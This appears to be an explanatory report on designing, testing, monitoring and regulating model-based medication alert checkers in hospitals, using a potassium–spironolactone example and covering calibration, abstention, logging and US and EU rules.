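Feature weights show how much each fact contributed to the model's output. For the potassium order, a display might list "potassium +0.31, age +0.12". A prescriber can look up the potassium result but has nothing to compare with the 0.31. Some doctors in Nagendran's dosing study commented that the facts listed as important did not seem physiologically plausible. The weights don't show whether the model was wrong or had found a real pattern that doctors don't recognize.

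A written rationale is easier to understand but can mislead in a different way. Spitzer and colleagues note that a language model's explanation may not accurately describe how it produced its answer. Written rationales also take time to read. The step-by-step explanations in their study averaged 189 words, which is far too long for an alert that a prescriber might see several times a day.

Most medication alerts are best explained by showing the rule and the patient data that met its conditions. A learned system may have no such rule, but it can show the patient facts, with their dates, behind a specific concern. The prescriber can then judge the concern on its merits, even though those facts don't fully explain the model.

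### Two alerts for the same potassium order

Suppose the invented patient's potassium result of 3.1 mmol/L is three weeks old when the prescriber orders potassium chloride. A generic alert might read:

> MAJOR INTERACTION: potassium chloride and spironolactone.
> Taking these drugs together may cause hyperkalemia. Use with caution and monitor potassium.
> Options: cancel the order, or override and select a reason.

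This is correct for every patient taking both drugs, so it gives the prescriber no way to tell whether this patient is at risk. A checkable version, based on the first branch of the decision tree, might read:

> No potassium result in the past 48 hours.
> Last result: 3.1 mmol/L (low), 21 days ago.
> Current drug: spironolactone 25 mg daily, last given today at 08:00.
> Hospital rule: measure potassium before giving a supplement with spironolactone. Open the protocol.
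> This rule does not consider kidney function.
> Options: order a potassium test now, enter a newer result from elsewhere, cancel the order, or continue and give a reason.

The prescriber can check the alert's central claim at a glance and disprove it by entering a newer result. The alert includes the evidence because students in Lyell's study often failed to use a reference that was one click away. The line about kidney function shows the prescriber what still needs checking. Once the prescriber orders the test, the alert should not return for this medication order unless the result is high or never arrives.

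The option to continue matters because even a correct rule may not suit a particular patient. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a child with a kidney disorder whose potassium chloride order exceeded the usual maximum dose. The alert was correct, but the child was losing potassium in the urine and a specialist had planned the treatment. A good alert would let the prescriber record that plan and would display it the next time someone renewed the order.

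When the decision tree gives no alert because the result is recent, the order screen could still show a line such as "Potassium 3.1 today, checked with spironolactone; kidney function not checked". That would make it harder for prescribers to mistake the lack of an alert for a full safety review.

A language model could supply facts for the same format. If a clinic note records that the patient stopped taking spironolactone, the alert could quote the sentence, give its date and link to the note. The alert should also show any later evidence that contradicts the note, such as a spironolactone prescription that the patient collected last week. Otherwise, an accurate quotation from an outdated note could lead the prescriber to dismiss a real interaction.

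Nobody has tested this design. The earlier potassium trials give reason to expect only modest effects on prescribing. Even an alert that is easy to check helps only if someone reads it. Lyell and colleagues also cite experiments in which people accepted wrong advice after looking at all the information they needed to reject it.

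## How a learned checker can be tested, limited and monitored

Even an alert that is easy to check must be right often enough to deserve the prescriber's attention. A learned system that worked at one hospital may do worse at another, so a hospital can test the system in stages, letting it affect patients only after it has passed the earlier tests.

### From old records to live use

1. Staff run the system on the hospital's own past orders, from a later period than the training data. The system should see only what the record contained when the prescriber placed each order. If it could read a potassium result that arrived four hours later, it would look better than it could ever be in practice.
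2. The system runs silently on live orders beside the existing rules. It records the alerts it would have shown, while prescribers see only the old ones. This reveals problems that a tidy extract of old records can hide, such as laboratory results that arrive late.
3. Pharmacists or physicians review a sample of orders from the silent period, both flagged and unflagged, without knowing which are which.
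4. The hospital shows the alerts to a small group, such as the pharmacists or one ward, and extends them if the results hold up.
5. Staff keep measuring performance after the release and can return to the old rules at any time.

Sheba Medical Center introduced MedAware in much this way. It switched to live alerts once performance was acceptable, though Graafsma and colleagues don't say what standard the hospital used. The South Korean children's system also started small, covering only outpatients and selected drugs. Turning the checker on ward by ward in random order, as the Dutch intensive care trial did with its units, would add a control group with little extra work.

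While the system runs silently, pharmacists intervene without seeing its alerts, so their interventions provide an independent list of problems to compare with those alerts. After release, the list is no longer independent because the alerts influence which problems pharmacists find.

Silent running cannot show how prescribers will respond to the alerts. It also raises an ethical problem, because the system may detect a dangerous order that staff have missed. The hospital should decide beforehand who will see the most serious silent alerts. A pharmacist could check them every few hours and record any intervention separately, so that it doesn't distort the comparison.

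### Reviewing the orders that raised no alert

Suppose prescribers enter 100,000 orders during the silent period. The system flags 1,000, and reviewers find 40 serious errors among them, a positive predictive value of 4%. That figure would be the same if the system had missed 10 serious errors (a sensitivity of 80%) or 400 (a sensitivity of 9%). The missed errors are among the 99,000 unflagged orders, so reviewing flagged orders can't reveal them.

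A small sample of unflagged orders does not help much when the error is rare. If the system misses one serious error in every 2,000 unflagged orders, it misses about 50 in total, which is more than it catches. The chance that reviewers find at least one of them in a random sample of *n* orders is

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

With 300 orders, the review has only a 14% chance of finding anything, so it would probably make a poor system look safe. A 95% chance requires about 6,000 orders.

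If reviewers find no errors at all, the same 3/*n* limit that applied to the penicillin studies shows how many the system could still have missed among the 99,000 unflagged orders:

| Unflagged orders reviewed, no serious error found | Errors the system could still have missed | Lowest plausible sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 990 | 4% |
| 3,000 | 99 | 29% |
| 29,700 | 10 | 80% |

At two minutes an order, reviewing the number of orders in the last row would take one pharmacist 990 hours, or about six months of full-time work. Pharmacists in the South Korean anticoagulant study could read every prescription on the chosen days because at least 2.6% of the prescriptions had a problem. Few hospitals would have enough pharmacist time to do the same for errors that occur a few times in 10,000 orders.

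Reviewers will find more missed errors if they concentrate on orders where errors are likely. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged orders involve high-risk drugs or scored just below the alert threshold. If reviewers read 1,000 of these and find five serious errors, that suggests the group contains about 20. Since the system caught 40, its estimated sensitivity is at most 40 out of 60, or 67%. A hospital that wanted 90% could reject the system on this evidence, but a high estimate from the same method would not be enough to approve one, because the other 95,000 unflagged orders may also contain errors. Even if reviewers read 1,000 of those and found none, as many as 285 could remain.

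Staff can check for rare errors with less work by entering 200 dangerous orders for invented patients in a test copy of the record system and counting how many the checker flags. This can expose a serious gap in an afternoon, but the result depends on how well the test orders resemble real mistakes. Reviewers can also look for signs of later harm, such as an order for an antidote or a very high potassium result, and trace them back to orders that the checker should have flagged.

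### Dividing the work between rules and a model

A hospital does not have to give a model control over every alert. It can keep a short list of combinations that always stop an order and let the model work only on the rest. The model could then have any of three powers:

| Power | Worst likely result | What the hospital should check first |
|---|---|---|
| Add alerts | More false alarms | Positive predictive value |
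| Rank alerts or orders for a pharmacist | A serious problem sits too low on the list for anyone to reach it | How many problems fall below the point where pharmacists usually stop |
| Suppress alerts | Nobody sees a warning that the old rules would have given | A large sample of the suppressed alerts |

It makes sense to grant these powers in that order, because adding alerts leaves the existing protection in place.

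Beaudoin and colleagues (2016) tested the first power on 515 antimicrobial prescriptions at a Canadian hospital. Their system joined hand-written rules to a learning module that derived further rules from past recommendations. Graafsma and colleagues give these results:

| | Rules alone | Learning module alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions flagged | 240 | 105 | 270 |
| Sensitivity | 94% | 31% | 96% |
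| Positive predictive value | 82% | 62% | 74% |
| Actionable alerts | 38 | 17 | 43 |

The module was a reasonable addition to the rules, though it would have been a very poor replacement for them. Of the 30 alerts it added, 5 (one in six) were actionable, about the same rate as for the original alerts.

A model can also be used offline to improve a rule. Kawazoe and colleagues (2013) trained models on 20,000 orders at a Japanese university hospital to propose dose limits for the eight drugs that most often caused alerts. The new limits would have halved the total number of alerts but increased it for four of the drugs. A pharmacist can inspect eight proposed limits and reject any that look wrong, and the software still applies them with a simple lookup.

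The case for a fixed list is strongest for the most severe alerts. A model trained to predict overrides would hide most of these alerts, even though Edrees and colleagues judged almost none of the overrides appropriate. If the model can't change the list, a bad training target or a faulty update can't remove these warnings.

However, the list has the same faults as the database it comes from. A changed drug code can silently disable a rule, and databases differ in which interactions they classify as severe. If the Brussels hospital had put its old potassium warnings on a protected list, no model could have removed the alert for a patient with low potassium.

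A hospital can limit this problem by choosing the list itself instead of copying the vendor's top severity level. Its pharmacists and physicians could include a combination only if they can't think of a patient who should receive both drugs. Automatic test orders could confirm every night that each rule still fires. Prescribers would still need a quick way past the stop, perhaps by calling a pharmacist, because in the warfarin trial a nearly hard stop delayed treatment that some patients needed.

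### The argument for keeping models away from recommendations

Some vendors want to restrict models much further. Staci Hermann, a vice president at Wolters Kluwer, argues in the company's *Trusted medication intelligence to support high-stakes clinical decisions* (2026) that fixed clinical rules should produce all medication recommendations. A language model could find, summarize and explain them, but could not change them, override them or generate its own. She wants experts to write the instructions for interaction, allergy and dose checks before any language model is involved, and to test the outputs against set thresholds. She also wants clinicians to be able to trace each answer to its source.

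Wolters Kluwer has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it sells UpToDate and LexiDrug, and would lose business if hospitals replaced licensed drug databases with general-purpose models.

Hermann's argument is convincing for facts that a database already holds, where a model can at best match the lookup. She cites a 2025 study in which a general-purpose language model scored only 54% on basic interaction checks, though newer models would probably score higher.

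The argument for fixed rules is weaker when deciding which alerts matter to a patient. Fixed rules guarantee consistent results, but those results can be wrong, as with the potassium alert that appears whatever the patient's potassium level. A better database would not have prevented most of the language model's failures in the NHS study. Hand-written decision trees are also fixed rules, so Hermann's position allows patient-specific alerts, but only where somebody has written the tree.

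Graafsma and colleagues, several of whom work in Dutch hospital pharmacies, view models more favorably. They call the logic of current systems "rigid and simple" and consider AI well suited to switching off alerts, changing their severity and adjusting their thresholds. They also acknowledge the lack of testing at outside hospitals. Neither they nor Hermann cites a trial comparing the two approaches, so a hospital choosing between them has to rely mostly on its own tests.

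### Probabilities that mean what they say

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often problems occur. Among orders that it scores at 5%, about one in 20 should have a problem. The AUROC does not measure calibration because it depends only on how the model ranks the orders, and halving every probability would leave that ranking unchanged.

Calibration matters when a hospital uses the probability to decide which orders to examine. If pharmacists will accept *k* false alarms for each real problem, they should examine every order with a probability above

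1 / (*k* + 1)

If 20 false alarms are acceptable for each real problem, the alert threshold is a predicted probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. If the model's probabilities are twice as high as they should be, an order at the threshold has a 2.4% chance of a problem. Pharmacists examining orders with that score would get about 41 false alarms for each real problem.

A model can lose its calibration when another hospital uses it. In the South Korean anticoagulant study, reviewers found problems more than three times as often at one hospital as at another, so a model calibrated at the hospital with the lower rate would probably give probabilities that are too low at the other. The study's combined score is not calibrated, because every rule-based alert gets the maximum value.

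To check calibration, staff can group the orders from the silent period by score and compare each group's average score with the share of its orders in which reviewers found a real problem. The low-scoring groups consist of unflagged orders, which is another reason to review some of them. The same check applies to a language model's confidence labels, where answers labeled 90% confident should be right about nine times in ten.

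### When the system should decline to answer

A checker needs a third output besides "problem" and "no problem found", for orders that it can't assess. If the invented patient's potassium result is out of date, for example, the system should abstain rather than guess the current value. It should also abstain when the notes contradict each other, when repeated runs give different answers, or when the patient is unlike those in the training data, such as a newborn when the system was trained on adults.

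After an abstention, the ordinary rule should take over. The prescriber may then get an unnecessary alert, but no protection disappears.

Abstaining can make a system look better than it is. Suppose 20 of 10,000 orders are harmful, and the system abstains on 15 of those and flags the other five. Its developer could report a sensitivity of 100% for the orders the system assessed, even though it flagged only 25% of the harmful ones. A fair report includes the share of orders on which the system abstained and how many of those were harmful. If the system abstains on a third of all orders, the hospital still needs the old rules or a pharmacist to check that third.

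### Keeping answers repeatable and traceable

If a prescriber and a pharmacist open the same order an hour apart, they should see the same advice unless the record has changed. The simplest way to ensure this with a language model is to run it once, store the answer, and run it again only when the record changes. Storing an answer doesn't make it more reliable, so testers should still run the model several times on the same records and measure how often its advice changes.

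The hospital also needs to know exactly which system produced each answer. For every alert, and every alert that the model suppressed, the log should contain:

- the versions of the model, its instructions and the drug database
- the patient data that the system read, with dates
- the score, the threshold and the final output
- what the user did next

Without a record of suppressed alerts, nobody could investigate a missed warning after an injury. Hospitals also need a record of model versions because a vendor can replace a model that runs on its own servers without any visible change in the hospital. A contract can require notice of such changes, and staff can rerun a fixed set of test records before accepting each new version. A log of edits can be incomplete, as the lead-test reminder showed, so saving a complete copy of each version is safer.

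Published studies rarely give enough detail for a hospital to judge a model before using it. Graafsma and colleagues found that none of the 10 studies they examined reported following a reporting guideline such as TRIPOD, a checklist for studies of prediction models.

### Monitoring and the way back

A model's training data become outdated as new drugs arrive and guidelines change, and they may cover too short a period to begin with. The US model that caught 99% of orders needing intervention used 181,407 orders from two weeks in July 2017, which included no orders for winter infections. The Canadian outlier model learned from records that ended in 2018, and its developers tested it in 2020. Changes in prescribing over those two years may have contributed to its weak results, though the study can't show how much.

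A live model also changes the data that hospitals use to retrain it. If prescribers correct the orders it flags, those mistakes become rarer in the record. Hidden alerts also provide no data on how prescribers would have responded to them.

One remedy is to show a small random share of the alerts that the model would hide. If it would hide 500 a day, showing 2% of them adds only 10 alerts a day but gives the hospital about 300 responses a month. Pharmacists can review the same 300 alerts, because relying on responses alone would again treat careless overrides as correct. If they find no useful alerts among the 300, up to about 1% of the hidden alerts, or 150 a month, could still be useful. A hospital would therefore want to combine several months of reviews before drawing a firm conclusion.

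Monthly reviews are too slow to detect a broken data feed. Staff can watch simpler measures every day, such as the number of alerts for each drug and the share of patients whose potassium result appears to be missing. If that share jumps from 8% to 60% overnight, the laboratory has probably changed a code. Slow failures are harder to notice, as the amiodarone reminder showed, so staff should also compare each month's figures with those from the same month a year earlier.

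The hospital should write down in advance what will make it switch the model off. Reasons might include the model missing a planted test order, a sudden change in missing data, or a serious injury after a suppressed alert. Someone on duty at night needs the authority to switch it off. Doing so should restore the old rules with all their alerts, because prescribers would take a screen without alerts as a sign that their orders are safe. Prescribers used to few alerts will see many more, so staff should rehearse the switch and tell users when it happens.

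### Differences between groups of patients

A good average can hide poor performance in a small group. If a system catches 93% of errors in adults and 60% in children, and children account for a tenth of all errors, its overall sensitivity is about 90%. A hospital that looked only at the overall figure would have no reason to restrict the system's use in children.

The obvious groups to check are those defined by age, kidney function, pregnancy, sex and ethnicity. Patients who rarely see a doctor or whose notes are in another language are also obvious groups, because their records contain less information the system can use. A patient with no recent blood tests may get a low risk score only because the record contains no abnormal results.

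The numbers in each patient group are usually small. If reviewers find 20 errors in pregnant patients and the system caught 18 of them, the estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 68% to 99%. Hospitals could pool their results to narrow this interval. Until they do, a hospital can limit the model to groups with enough evidence and use the ordinary rules for the others.

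### What US law requires

US law treats some decision support as a medical device, which brings it under the oversight of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency explains where it draws the line in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on January 6 and replaced with a slightly corrected version on January 29. The guidance is not binding, but the four criteria that it interprets come from a 2016 statute. Software for health professionals is not a device if it:

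1. does not analyze medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor
2. displays or analyzes medical information, such as diagnoses and laboratory results
3. supports the professional's decision without replacing or directing it
4. lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that he or she doesn't rely primarily on them

The FDA lists drug interaction and allergy notifications among its examples of software that is not a device, if they also meet the fourth criterion. Another example is software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin, a heart drug that is more dangerous when potassium is low. Software that estimates the likelihood of digoxin poisoning and recommends the antidote is a device, because it gives a specific directive in an emergency.

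A learned system can meet the fourth criterion. FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the system works, what data it learned from, how well it performed, and in which groups of patients it is untested or unreliable. The output should identify any missing or unexpected data for the patient. FDA also warns against overloading the user and suggests putting the most relevant information first.

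In one of FDA's examples, an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites recommends follow-up after a mammogram. It counts as a device because the doctor can't see which facts it used, which of them influenced the recommendation, or whether the test data were independent of the training data. An outlier detector that displayed only "unusual order" would probably count as a device for similar reasons. An alert that quoted the potassium result and the hospital's rule would be much less likely to count as one.

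The guidance leaves some cases unclear. FDA considers that software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion, because the user has too little time to review the advice. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that FDA has not defined which decisions are time-critical. The same interaction alert might be acceptable in a clinic but doubtful in an emergency department. It is also unclear how the criterion applies to suppressed alerts, since a prescriber can't review the basis for a warning that never appeared.

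According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, software previously had to offer a list of treatment options to avoid FDA regulation. The agency now won't enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

The fourth criterion covers only whether prescribers can check the advice, and they may not do so. The students who missed errors could have opened a drug reference with one click. FDA acknowledges the risk of automation bias, but it doesn't review the accuracy of software outside the device definition before hospitals use it, so a hospital's own tests may be the only independent ones.

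A separate US rule from 2024, known as HTI-1, required developers of certified health-record software to give users information about the predictive models they supply, including the training data, intended use and validation results. In December 2025 the health department proposed removing these requirements. A hospital that wants the information would be wise to require it in the contract.

### What EU law requires

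The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra requirements on high-risk systems, including risk management, activity logs, human oversight and data quality checks. AI software that is a medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent body to assess it.

These requirements do not yet apply to medical devices. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. According to the law firm CMS, the requirements will apply to AI in medical devices from August 2, 2028, a year later than originally planned. Existing device law applies until then. The amendment also lets more developers and users of AI process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. That could help hospitals compare a checker's performance across patient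 groups.

The 2028 date may not matter for medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would exempt devices from the AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* notes that the Commission could later reimpose specific ones. The European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform on December 3, 2026, and kept most of the proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

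The German association TÜV-Verband responded that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent inspections could create new risks for patients. Its members carry out such inspections, so they have a financial interest in keeping them. The committee's vote does not change the law, and the 2028 date stands unless Parliament and the member states agree on the reform.
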